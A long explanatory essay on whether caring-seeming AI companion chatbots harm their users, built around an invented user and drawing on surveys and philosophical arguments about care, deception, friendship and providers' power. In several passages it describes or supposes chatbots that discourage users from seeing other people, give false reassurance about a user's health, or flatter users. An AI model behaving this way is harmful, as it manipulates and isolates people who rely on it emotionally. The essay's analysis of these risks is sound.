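# AI products that feel caring: whether they can harm their users, and how to weigh benefit against long-run cost

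## What it means for an AI product to feel caring, and what counts as harm

People mostly use AI chatbots to look things up or get work done, but some also talk to them about loneliness, a breakup or a bad week, and come away feeling cared for. These chatbots include general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Psychologists, philosophers, developers and, more recently, lawyers disagree about whether these conversations do people good in the long run. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words to answer different questions.

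Ruth, an invented user, is 41, keeps the books for a building firm, and moved to a new city after her divorce. She has a sister she likes to ring in the evening and colleagues who go out on Thursdays. Every night before sleep, she talks to a chatbot for about 45 minutes. It brings up things she mentioned on Tuesday, asks how the meeting went, and tells her she is coping better than she thinks. She feels better after every talk and, if asked, would sincerely give the app five stars.

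Ruth's star ratings are evidence only of how she feels around midnight. Before calling the product good for her, we would want to know whether she still feels better the next morning and what the 45 minutes a night replaced. They add up to roughly 270 hours a year, and losing that much television is probably a smaller loss than losing that much time on the phone to her sister. We would also want to know how she would take it if the company shut the app down, and whether she really is coping better than she thinks, because if she isn't, someone ought to tell her. The hardest thing to find out is how she would be doing by now if she had never installed the app, because nobody can observe that.

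### Feeling cared for and being better off

Apparent care is behaviour that a user experiences as concern for them, whether or not anything in the system cares. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper on how such products could hurt people, defines an AI companion similarly. Any system that provides companionship counts, whatever its designer intended it for, and the bond only has to seem mutual to the user.

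Computer programs seemed caring to their users long before ChatGPT. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in a typed sentence and turning the sentence back into a question. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked why. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. This is usually cited as the first recorded case, and it is a clear one because the program was too simple for anyone to wonder whether it had feelings about her.

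Three questions are worth keeping apart here. Does the user feel cared for? Does the system care? Is the user better off?

Only users can say whether they feel cared for. Surveys can collect their answers, but the wording of the questions matters more than one would expect. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, while 59% agreed that it gives them the support they need. So at least 23% agreed that AI gives them the support they need but did not agree that it cares. One respondent said that AI does not care about them but added that "it is good at making me feel like it does". A person can feel cared for without believing that the AI cares, so a survey question about belief will miss some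 of the people who feel cared for.

Whether an AI system cares is a fact about the system, and users' testimony is weak evidence of it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports in the survey's full tables that 35% of users disagreed that AI cares and 26% took neither side, so users are about evenly split. Among the heaviest users, 53% agreed, compared with 12% of the lightest. Some of these users must be wrong, and spending more hours with a chatbot does not obviously help someone find out whether it cares.

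How the user's life goes is a separate question. In the same survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after using AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. These figures measure mood, with no comparison, so they don't show whether the users are better off. Knowing whether the system cares wouldn't settle the question either, because a loving mother can harm her son by smothering him, and a paperback thriller can help someone through a bad winter without being able to care about anyone.

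### How many people use AI this way

Nobody has a single good number, mostly because each survey draws the boundary somewhere else.

The highest adult figure comes from Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults about their habits before starting a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants, and few had used a product built for companionship. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but everyone came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Such people spend more time online than most, so 33% is probably higher than the national rate.

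American figures from 2026 are lower. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a chart from the same survey, puts companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, 20% used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those over 65, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

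The Elon researchers' figure, 27% of adult internet users, is much higher than Pew's 4% for companionship because it covers more uses. It includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusing oneself. Two thirds of this group had used AI for entertainment, and only about a fifth had turned to it when lonely. That fifth is about 5% of adult internet users, so the two American surveys roughly agree when they measure similar uses.

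For someone like Ruth, who talks every night, the most relevant figure is the British 4% for daily use. The same share of American adults would be more than ten million people. Adult surveys also leave out teenagers, who may use AI companions the most. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children and technology, that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

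### Worse off than what?

A product harms Ruth if it makes her worse off than she would have been in some alternative. Philosophers' standard version of this idea is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it. Knox and colleagues adopt this account and use two alternatives for comparison, one in which the AI companion does not exist and one in which its makers have designed it more responsibly. A person is harmed if she is worse off overall than she would have been in either alternative. "Overall" means that good and bad effects on the same person offset each other. Benefits to other people don't cancel the harm, and the person harmed could be someone other than the user, such as Ruth's sister.

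Suppose we could measure how well Ruth's life is going on a scale from 0 to 100. (We can't, and what the scale should measure depends on one's theory of wellbeing.) She was at 50 when she installed the app, and a year later she is at 56. Whether the app helped or harmed her depends on what we compare the 56 with.

| Compared with | Score there | Ruth's 56 is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth a year ago | 50 | 6 higher | None: she may have improved for other reasons |
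| No app, evenings of television | 52 | 4 higher | The app benefits her |
| No app, calls to her sister and Thursdays out | 61 | 5 lower | The app harms her |
| A better-designed app that nudges her towards people | 64 | 8 lower | The app harms her |

Only the bottom three rows are comparisons in the required sense. Ruth will use the top row because she remembers last year, but it is the least informative, because people often get less lonely in the year after a move, with or without an app.

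The television row and the better-design row can both be true, in which case the app benefits Ruth compared with having no app and harms her compared with the app she could have had. People already think this way about cars without seat belts. Most owners were better off than they would have been walking, but the missing belts still harmed some of them.

Knox and colleagues count a product as harmful if its users fare worse than they would under even one viable alternative. This could make harm too easy to claim, because one can always imagine a better product, and then everything on the market harms its users. To avoid this, a critic should name the design change, say why it would help, and show that somebody could build it. One of the paper's examples passes this test fairly easily. A companion whose messages jealously discourage a user from seeing other people could leave him isolated,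 and a version without such messages would not be hard to make. The behaviour seems to exist, though not widely. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 6% of respondents said their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people.

Which comparison to use depends on who is deciding. When Ruth decides whether to open the app tonight, she can only choose among options that already exist, so her comparison is with no app or with a rival she could download. A developer deciding what to ship next month can choose the better design, and being better than no app is a poor defence for shipping a worse one.

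Knox and colleagues add the restriction that a failure to benefit does not count as harm. Their brief reason is that the same failure may also be present in the world used for comparison. If the chatbot leaves Ruth exactly as lonely as she would have been without it, she has not benefited, but she is no worse off. Calling this harm would make every useless product harmful. The restriction seems right when the alternative is no product.

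The comparative definition of harm is less convincing when the alternative is a better design. If the only flaw in Ruth's app is that it never suggests ringing her sister, and a version that did so would have brought her to 64, the definition counts the missing 8 points as a harm because she is worse off than she would have been with that version. Yet this is almost purely a failure to benefit her. The difficulty is an old one for the comparative account. Someone who buys a friend a present and then keeps it leaves the friend worse off than if he had handed it over, but few people would call this harm. For a practical judgement about a product, it seems best to state the size of the gap and the alternative it refers to, rather than argue over whether to call it a harm.

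Read loosely, the restriction can also hide losses that anyone would count as harms. In one version of the earlier example, Ruth would have spent her evenings on the phone to her sister if she hadn't had the app, and would have become less lonely. If her loneliness instead stays level all year, a reviewer looking for damage will find no decline and conclude that the app merely failed to help. Her loss is an example of displacement, which happens when time or requests for help go to the AI instead of to people. Kirk and colleagues make a related distinction between direct harm and opportunity cost, the value of whatever a person gives up by spending her time this way, and they suspect opportunity cost in part of their own trial. An opportunity cost can't be seen in the user's own record, because nothing in it got worse. Detecting it requires a comparison with someone who did something else.

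### How researchers measure the difference

The easiest way to assess the effects of chatbots is to ask people how chatbots have affected them. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a poll of 496 Americans in which 10% thought chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% thought they had made it worse, 45% noticed no change, and the rest had never used one. Researchers can also ask the public how chatbots affect other people. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, the split was 49% to 23%. None of these numbers measures an effect, because respondents can't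 observe how lonely they or others would have been without chatbots.

Researchers therefore ask people about their present state and use the study's design to make the comparison. They often use two questionnaires, the UCLA Loneliness Scale and the World Health Organization's WHO-5. The UCLA scale measures how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out, or has people around her but not with her. In the eight-item version, each answer scores from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 8 and 32. The WHO-5 covers how much of the past two weeks the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested on waking, and interested in her daily life. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and the sum is multiplied by four to give a result between 0 and 100. Kirk and colleagues used both. The scales have a decent record, but they rely on self-reports, and a person with no friends can score high on the WHO-5.

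Points on the two scales aren't equivalent, so researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores normally spread around the average. Suppose loneliness scores have an SD of 5, and a trial ends with the chatbot group averaging 17.5 and the comparison group 18.0. The difference of 0.5 points, divided by 5, is 0.1 SD. On a WHO-5 with an SD of 20, an effect of the same size would be 2 points out of 100. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.1 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This average effect is small, but it could also come from one person in ten improving by a full SD while the other nine don't change.

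Detecting small effects also requires large studies, because two groups will differ a little by chance even if the chatbot does nothing. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it would contain the true effect in 95 out of 100 studies. The interval extends about 0.09 SD either side of the estimate with 1,000 people in each group, and about 0.28 SD with 100, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 0.1 SD from none.

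Rainie and Husser sorted the Elon respondents by how socially connected they are. Among the least connected, 23% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family, compared with 4% of the most connected. Talking to AI may weaken people's other ties. Or people with few ties may look for someone to talk to, in which case the AI might even be helping. Something else, such as an illness or a move like Ruth's, could also cause both the isolation and the preference. The figures fit all three explanations, so they don't show which is right.

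Randomisation lets us estimate how people like Ruth would have fared without the app. If we randomly assign 2,000 people in her position to get the app or not, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before, including sisters, divorces and whatever nobody thought to ask about. A later gap in their scores then comes from the app or from chance, and we can calculate how likely chance is to produce a gap of that size. What the comparison group receives also determines which kind of harm a trial can detect. If its members get no chatbot, the trial compares having the product with not having it. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot and randomised how strongly it acted to form a bond with the user, so their main comparison is between designs. They also recruited a separate group who talked to the AI only once, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or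 the other, and the researchers call that comparison non-causal.

Randomised trials can also contain ordinary correlations, which are easy to mistake for causal effects. Knox and colleagues cite a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) to show that intensive chatbot use can produce "the opposite of companionship", because people who used the chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness. The experiment randomised several things, such as whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, but not how much they used it. Heavy use may have made these people lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have used the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps only partly, because people can become lonely partway through the month and then use the chatbot more.

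## Arguments about care that may be only apparent

Some objections to AI companions don't depend on trial results, and would apply to Ruth even if she scored well on every loneliness questionnaire. Philosophers have argued that such a product deceives its user, stands in for a friend without being one, and leaves a company in charge of something the user has become attached to.

It is less clear what these arguments would show about Ruth, because people who make them often shift from one kind of conclusion to another. They may mean that the product harms her, meaning that she is worse off than she would have been in some stated alternative. Or they may mean that somebody wrongs her. If a neighbour lets himself into her flat, reads her diary and puts it back, she has a complaint against him even if she never finds out and her life goes on exactly as before. Or her life may merely lack something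 good. It may be a pity that she never learned the cello, but nobody has treated her badly and she is no worse off than she would have been.

### What care is

Nel Noddings, whose book *Caring* (1984) is one of the founding works of care ethics, treated caring as a relation that both people take part in. The carer attends closely to the other person and for a while puts that person's aims ahead of her own. The caring is incomplete until the other person recognises and receives it. For Noddings, if a father lies awake worrying about his daughter but she thinks he despises her, his caring is incomplete.

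Ruth does her part every night by taking what the chatbot writes as care and responding to it. But her response can only complete care that a carer has begun, and if nothing in the system attends to her or wants anything for her, no care has begun. Noddings gives the feeling of being cared for more importance than most philosophers do, but even on her account that feeling doesn't prove that anyone cares.

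Joan Tronto, a political theorist, was more concerned with whether the work of care gets done. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she held that good care has to be both responsive and competent. To be responsive, the carer must notice how the other person takes the care, instead of assuming that he wants what she would want, and must watch for the abuses that his dependence makes possible. Competence takes more than meaning well. A bored nurse who dresses a wound properly is more competent than a devoted husband who infects it. Ruth can't judge competence by how a conversation feels. If she has had chest pains for a week and the chatbot soothes her to sleep, she has received dangerously bad care, even though she feels cared for.

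In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall linked care to welfare more directly, by defining welfare in terms of care. What is good for Ruth, on his view, is whatever someone who cared about her *should* want for her, for her own sake. Such a person may fail to want it, out of fear or ignorance, and the definition works even if nobody cares about Ruth. It reverses the order one might expect, in which we first work out what is good for Ruth, and caring about her means wanting it.

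This gives us a way to test a chatbot without knowing whether it cares. For any message it sends Ruth at midnight, we can ask whether a well-informed person who cared about her would want her to get it. That person might well want her to hear that Tuesday's meeting was not a disaster, but probably wouldn't want her to get such reassurance from an app every night for a year if she would otherwise get it from her sister.

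People who sincerely care can fail this test too. Suppose a mother drives her grown son everywhere because he panics on buses. She loves him, and he knows it and is grateful, so both parts Noddings described seem to be there. Ten years later he still can't take a bus and she is 74. Noddings could fairly reply that the mother attended to his fear and lost sight of him, but then love and gratitude were not enough. Tronto would say the care was incompetent, and Darwall that the mother wanted something for her son that she shouldn't have wanted. People call it enabling when a woman keeps paying her brother's gambling debts, though she may do it entirely out of love.

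So anyone who wants to get from "the chatbot doesn't care about Ruth" to "the chatbot harms Ruth" has to add a further premise.

### Deception

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made the best-known argument from deception in "The March of the Robot Dogs" (2002), long before anyone could hold a conversation with such a product. He was writing about robot pets. In outline:

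1. A robot pet has no feelings for its owner.
2. The owner can get much out of the relationship only by deluding himself about this.
3. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
4. So the owner's comfort depends on his breaching a duty, and a company that encourages the delusion acts wrongly.

Sparrow later developed the argument with Linda Sparrow in work on robots that look after old people. According to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), they added the premise that people want someone to care about them. A social robot has no real feelings to offer, so it can't satisfy this wish and can only seem to by deceiving people.

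The newest version is "Against Imaginary Friends", by Sparrow and James Brown, the February cover article of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM (2026). According to Monash University's summary of the research, *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, they object to companies "designing to deceive", that is, marketing digital companions as caring and emotionally invested when the products cannot feel.

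An obvious reply is that users know the chatbot isn't real. The Sentience Institute reports that participants in a survey of 202 people and in 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people often began by volunteering that they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Banks, a researcher who talked to subscribers of a companion app, told Scientific American that the subscribers understood this too, and that they added something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

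These findings weaken the premise that people must delude themselves to benefit, but they don't refute it. In the Elon University survey, more than a third of users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. If AI systems don't care, Sparrow's premise could still be true of a large minority. People who volunteer for an interview about their chatbot may also hide such beliefs to avoid looking foolish.

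A defender of the deception argument can also say that knowing a chatbot isn't human doesn't keep users from being deceived. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues this against bills that would make chatbots disclose that they are not human. It says most people already know that, and the design encourages them to perceive a connection anyway. The Prindle Institute (2025) similarly contrasts chatbots with pets, since a dog may offer some of the intimacy of friendship but never pretends to be human.

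The effect seems real, but "deception" may be the wrong word for it. A stick in a glass of water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and they are not deceived, because they don't act as if it were bent. People also cry at films they know are fiction. If Ruth feels warmth when the chatbot asks about her meeting, but would readily say that the chatbot is software, the product has moved her without giving her a false belief.

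False beliefs about a user's own life seem more dangerous. Ruth's chatbot tells her that she is coping better than she thinks. She may know that no person is speaking and still take the remark as an informed opinion, because she has told the chatbot about all her bad days. If the remark is false and she puts off seeing a doctor because of it, it has harmed her, and a notice saying "I am an AI" would not have prevented that. The same false reassurance from a kind friend would have done as much harm, so the harm comes from the reassurance and doesn't depend on whether the system cares.

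Vincent Müller, a philosopher of technology, thinks it is not always wrong, all things considered, for a product to deceive its user about whether it cares. He wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that such deception is problematic unless a large enough gain in utility counters it. He had in mind robots such as Paro, a mechanical seal that care homes give to residents for comfort, and asked whether feeling cared for by a machine might sometimes be progress. He didn't say how large the gain must be. Many people would accept quite a lot of deception if stroking the seal calms a frightened woman with dementia. Deceiving Ruth is harder to accept, because she is 41 and the company could simply tell her the truth.

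Some critics would object to apparent care however much it benefited the user. *Knowledge Isn't Power* describes an argument by Sharkey and Sharkey that old people lose dignity when they treat robotic babies or animals as if they were alive, and concludes that no standard of informed consent is likely to satisfy someone who puts dignity first. This objection applies even if users know that the care is only apparent. But those who make it have to explain why a competent adult may not decide for herself what is beneath her dignity, and telling an 80-year-old that she may not keep the robot seal she likes isn't obviously respectful either. Sparrow and Brown suspect that people recommend companions for the old that they wouldn't consider desirable for the young. That would be disrespectful, but the double standard may be weaker now that companion apps are popular among teenagers than it was when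 robot seals were the main example.

Monash's summary also contains a different kind of claim, about displacement. Sparrow says that every interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human, and according to the magazine's note on its cover, digital companions ultimately increase social isolation. These claims could be true of a product that involves no deception, and they are false of anyone who would have spent the same hour watching television. Sparrow also worries that companions let governments avoid their responsibilities, which is a concern about displaced budgets. If a council buys 500 companions and then cuts its visiting service, people lose human contact, including some who never switched their companion on.

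### Friendship and reciprocity

Most people who deny that a chatbot can be a friend point out that it doesn't care about you. Micah Lott and William Hasselberger agree, but think that there is an equally important problem on the user's side. You can't be a friend *to* a chatbot, Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue, because there is nothing there for you to care about in the right way. The argument can be set out in four steps:

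1. Being someone's friend involves caring about that person's good for its own sake.
2. This makes sense only if the friend has a good of its own.
3. A chatbot is a tool, and a tool has no good of its own.
4. So nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be a friend to one.

The argument depends on what "a good of its own" means, which they explain with a car and a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But we can't say what counts as a car in good condition without mentioning what people want cars for. A camel's heart and lungs keep the camel itself alive, and a vet can understand them without asking what people use camels for. A collector may love a car for its lines or its history. But if he said he cared about neither and was polishing it purely for the car's own sake, we would wonder whether he thought it was alive.

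Users of companion apps will object that they love Violet or Erin, the character the software presents, rather than the software itself, and that a character seems quite unlike a car. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an invented product, Lamentbot, which talks like a person in despair so that trainee therapists can practise on it. A virus that made Lamentbot cheerful would break it. The character's well-being is therefore separate from how well the product works, and people designed the character, including its misery, to serve their own purpose. Lott and Hasselberger also note that when the maker of Replika changed its companions in 2023, most of the upset users seemed to miss what the companions had given them, and few worried that the companions were suffering.

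Several writers had already defended one-sided attachments. Kate Darling, a roboticist, compares robots with pets and points out that we can care for something that doesn't care back. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, proposes a category of "e-friendship" based on one-way affection. Lott and Hasselberger accept that people feel such affection, but they object that both writers overlook what the object of that affection would have to be like. They think genuine friendship with an animal is possible because a dog, for example, has a life that can go well or badly, so its owner can want it to go well for the dog's sake.

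The premise most open to attack is that a chatbot has no good of its own. Being made for a purpose can't rule out having such a good, because breeders produce dogs for company, and Lott and Hasselberger count those dogs as having lives of their own. Their account relies on the idea that living things maintain themselves. Someone who thinks interests come from the capacity to suffer would say that a machine that could suffer had a good of its own, even if it wasn't alive. Lott and Hasselberger limit their claim to present systems and admit that they can't fully explain what it means to have a good of one's own. The premise is plausible for present systems, but it isn't proven.

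John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, reaches the opposite conclusion about friendship. In "The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship" (2019), he argues that robots could plausibly be friends even in Aristotle's demanding sense, in which friends share values, wish each other well, and treat each other honestly and as rough equals. Critics say a robot could only fake goodwill. Danaher replies that we never observe goodwill directly in human friends either, but infer it from how they behave over time. He argues that if a robot behaved the same way just as consistently, we would have the same grounds for inferring its goodwill.

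Danaher later developed this into *ethical behaviourism*, the view that if an entity consistently behaves like one we already treat as mattering morally, we should treat it as mattering too. He thinks behaviour is the evidence we have to go on, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a robot than we do of each other. He doesn't deny that inner feelings exist or matter.

Lamentbot is a hard case for Danaher. It consistently behaves like someone in despair, but few people would conclude that it is in despair. An actor playing King Lear also behaves like someone in despair, and we can tell that he isn't by watching him offstage. A behaviourist might say that we should look for behaviour outside the role in Lamentbot too. But if there is none, then either Lamentbot is suffering or consistent behaviour is weaker evidence than Danaher thinks. It does look weaker for language models, because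 developers train them on the writing of people who did care, and a system trained this way would produce caring sentences whether or not it cared.

When a friend drives across town at three in the morning, the drive is evidence that she cares, partly because she gives something up to make it. Replying at that hour is no harder for a chatbot than replying at noon. And if Ruth's card expires and the companion stops answering, a strict behaviourist should count that behaviour against the product, because a friend would not act that way.

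This dispute matters less to the question of harm than one might expect. If Danaher is right, Ruth has a friend in the app, but friends can be bad for people. If Lott and Hasselberger are right, she has no friend there and misses out on certain things that friends give each other. They mention the pleasure of seeing a friend do well and of having helped, and the practice in patience, honesty and forgiveness that comes from having to put up with somebody. Users often praise AI companions for making no such demands on them.

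Whether Ruth loses these goods depends on her contact with her sister. If the two of them still talk most evenings, Ruth already has these goods, and the app's inability to supply them does her no harm. Danaher himself suggests that robot friends could complement and even enhance human friendships.

Lott and Hasselberger go further at the end of their paper. They suggest that companions train people to expect relationships to centre on themselves, and so may damage their capacity for friendship. That would be a serious harm. The paper gives reasons to worry about it but no evidence that it happens. Fifty weeks of undemanding conversation might make Ruth less patient with her sister, or might make her better company on Thursdays because she has already complained about work to the chatbot.

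They also call the idea of a technological fix for loneliness a "conceptual confusion", arguing that the only true solution is friendship and no tool can be a friend. This doesn't follow, because a tool can help people connect with others without being a friend itself. A hearing aid can end a man's isolation by letting him follow the conversation at dinner. A chatbot that helped Ruth rehearse an awkward call to an old friend might do something similar. Their argument does count against a tool marketed as a friend, as many companion products are.

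### Power

Ruth's chatbot can change overnight without her doing anything. Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, thinks this is the central moral problem with AI companions and that debates about whether they have feelings have distracted people from it. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that the company providing a companion app is a third party to what looks like a relationship between two. The company can rewrite how the companion treats the user, and it does so from outside the conversation, where the user can't call it to account. Lange calls this position *unilateral relationship revision power*.

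He says ordinary relationships meet three conditions that this one fails. What each person contributes comes from that person and doesn't follow an outsider's specification. No outsider can decide at will how either person behaves towards the other. And no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship continues unchanged. The company behind a companion can edit its temperament. Parents can set a nanny's hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else.

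From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who deliberately leads others to rely on him takes on obligations about that reliance.
2. Companies design companions so that users will expect what they expect of a personal relationship, including commitment, safety in confiding, and someone who answers for how they are treated.
3. A product that its provider can rewrite at will cannot support those expectations.
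4. So there is a serious moral reason against designing it that way, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Lange supports the claim about reliance with the example of a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's confidence. Once the client depends on her, she can't escape responsibility by saying she never formally promised anything. If her firm wrote the script she used to win that confidence, the firm has obligations too. A disclaimer in the contract wouldn't remove those obligations, and for the same reason he thinks a companion app's terms of service don't settle the matter.

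He thinks this has three consequences. When the companion expresses concern for Ruth, nobody in the conversation has committed themselves to anything. When she confides in it, people she isn't talking to decide what happens to what she said. And if an update makes it cold, she has nobody to confront. She can tell the companion that she feels betrayed, but it didn't make the decision, and if the company apologized, it would be apologizing to her as a customer.

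The argument is narrower than it may seem. It doesn't apply to novelists, who have complete control over characters whom readers love but don't invite readers to rely on those characters' commitment to them. It also wouldn't apply to a companion that Ruth ran on her own computer and that nobody else could alter. It applies in a weaker form to general-purpose assistants when the provider can foresee that people will use them as companions and allows it.

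Lange says that the company behind Ruth's app does something wrong even if it never uses this power to harm her, whether by shipping a bad update, selling what she tells it or shutting down, because it keeps inviting expectations that it has arranged not to be bound by. This is plausible for a user who has come to count on the companion. A landlord who tells his tenant that the flat is hers for as long as she likes, while keeping the right to evict her on a day's notice, has not been honest with her, even if he never uses the right.

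It is less plausible for someone who expects the app to change. Ruth may have read about updates to other products and assume that in two years hers will have changed or disappeared. Lange answers that the design produces the expectation whatever the user believes. But an expectation that someone doesn't believe is closer to a feeling, and it isn't clear that a company breaks faith with her by failing to honour a feeling she discounts. The wrong seems greater the more the user relies on the product and the more the company encouraged her to.

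The risk may also be part of what seems objectionable about the unharmed case. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that an update ruins the app for Ruth, and this would lower her by 8 points on the imaginary 0–100 scale of how well her life is going, then she carries an expected loss of 0.8 points a year, even in years when nothing happens. Similarly, a drunk driver who hurts nobody has still put people in danger. A company could address this complaint by making bad updates rarer, but that wouldn't address Lange's.

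A design that wrongs users less could still harm them more, because a company that can revise a companion can also repair it. OpenAI used this control to make ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025 and to undo the change within days. If Ruth's companion began encouraging her to skip meals, she would be much better off if a company could rewrite it that night. The version on her own computer, to which Lange's objection doesn't apply at all, would go on encouraging her until she noticed.

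Lange's practical proposals mostly avoid this problem because they restrain the power without abolishing it. A provider shouldn't have the companion say that it will always be there unless the provider is prepared to keep that promise. It should consider independent review of updates that affect established users, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. It should also help people move elsewhere if the service closes, and give notice before changing a companion's personality, though emergency repairs would need an exception. He concedes that these measures only partly replace what a human friend's answerability provides.

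### Harms, wrongs and missing goods

The table sorts the arguments by what each would establish about Ruth if its premises were true.

| Argument | Kind of conclusion | What would show that Ruth is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| The product makes her believe that it cares when it doesn't (Sparrow) | A wrong | She acts on the belief and it costs her something |
| Companions offend against a person's dignity (Sharkey and Sharkey) | A wrong | She loses the respect or company of other people |
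| The provider can rewrite the companion at will (Lange) | A wrong | An update leaves her worse off than she would have been without the app |
| She can't be a friend to an AI (Lott and Hasselberger) | A missing good | The app takes the place of a friendship she would have had |
| Companions train people to be self-centred (Lott and Hasselberger) | A harm | She treats people worse than similar people without the app do |
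| Companions replace human contact (Sparrow and Brown) | A harm | She sees or calls people less than she would have |

The two arguments in the harm rows are the ones that depend on how users behave, which philosophers have no special way of finding out. *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) depends on this too. It argues that chatbot "friends" are harmful, and also hostile, because they undermine the user's interests while furthering those of the company that built them. The company's profit is a reason to look hard for harm, but it doesn't show how much there is, since companies profit from products that help their customers, such as hearing aids, as well as from ones that harm them, such as casino gambling.

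The lack of a good such as friendship becomes a harm when the person would have had it without the app. Ruth, for example, would have spent her evenings on the phone to her sister. A housebound man who has outlived his relatives and would otherwise watch television lacks friendship with or without the app, and it would be fair to ask why nobody visits him. But withholding the app because it isn't a real friend wouldn't give him one, so it would be a strange way to show concern.

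Claims that a product wrongs its users are different, because good trial results can't refute them. If a company tells users that its product loves them, it has lied even if a trial finds that they sleep better afterwards. Müller and Lange both allow that benefits can outweigh a wrong. But on Lange's view the company's duty to the user remains even then, so a company that was right to launch a companion may owe users a warning before changing it.

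One case is hard to classify. Ruth falsely believes that the chatbot loves her, but she never finds out and never acts on the belief in a way that harms her. People who think that only how a life feels matters will say she has lost nothing. Others will say she has, for the same reasons that many people would refuse Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which would give them a lifetime of pleasant illusions. But Ruth would also have lacked the chatbot's love if she had never installed it, so anyone who counts this as a harm has to hold that the false belief is bad for her in itself.

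## Satisfaction now and a life that goes well

We need to know what makes a life go well to judge the value of Ruth's five-star rating, and whether a false belief can be bad for her even if it has no bad consequences. Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for Ruth only because of what she can do with it, but pleasure or friendship may be good for her even if it leads to nothing else.

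Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) divides theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and most philosophers still use this division. Hedonists think Ruth's life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her whether or not she wants them. On all three theories, a product can satisfy her every night and still leave her worse off, though for different reasons.

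### Adding up the pleasure

The simplest hedonism is Jeremy Bentham's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that he valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. On this view, Ruth's nightly talk does her real good whether or not anything in the chatbot cares about her.

But the talk fills only 45 minutes of perhaps 16 waking hours. Suppose we could score each hour from −10 (agony) to +10 (bliss). Suppose also that talking to the chatbot is one point an hour more pleasant than talking to her sister, who interrupts and wants to discuss her new kitchen. Ruth then gains 0.75 points a night by choosing the chatbot. If regular calls to her sister would make each of her other waking hours 0.05 points better, missing them cancels that gain. If they would make each of those hours half a point better, she loses about ten times what she gains. Ruth would never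 notice a difference of 0.05 points an hour, and a rating she gives at midnight might not reflect a much larger loss.

Even a hedonist can think that a less soothing evening is the better one. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no single feeling in common. He suggests that pleasures are alike in that we want them while we are having them. In a version of hedonism based on this idea, the better state of mind is the one the person prefers. Parfit's example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Ruth might similarly prefer an hour of thinking clearly about her divorce to an hour of being told that none of it was her fault.

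### The experience machine

For decades most philosophers believed that a single thought experiment had refuted hedonism. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you unknowingly floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If only experiences mattered, you should plug in, but Nozick thought most of us wouldn't, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, and we want to be a certain sort of person. He later added that we wouldn't wish our children a happy life in which their friends laughed at them and their spouses were unfaithful, even if they never found out.

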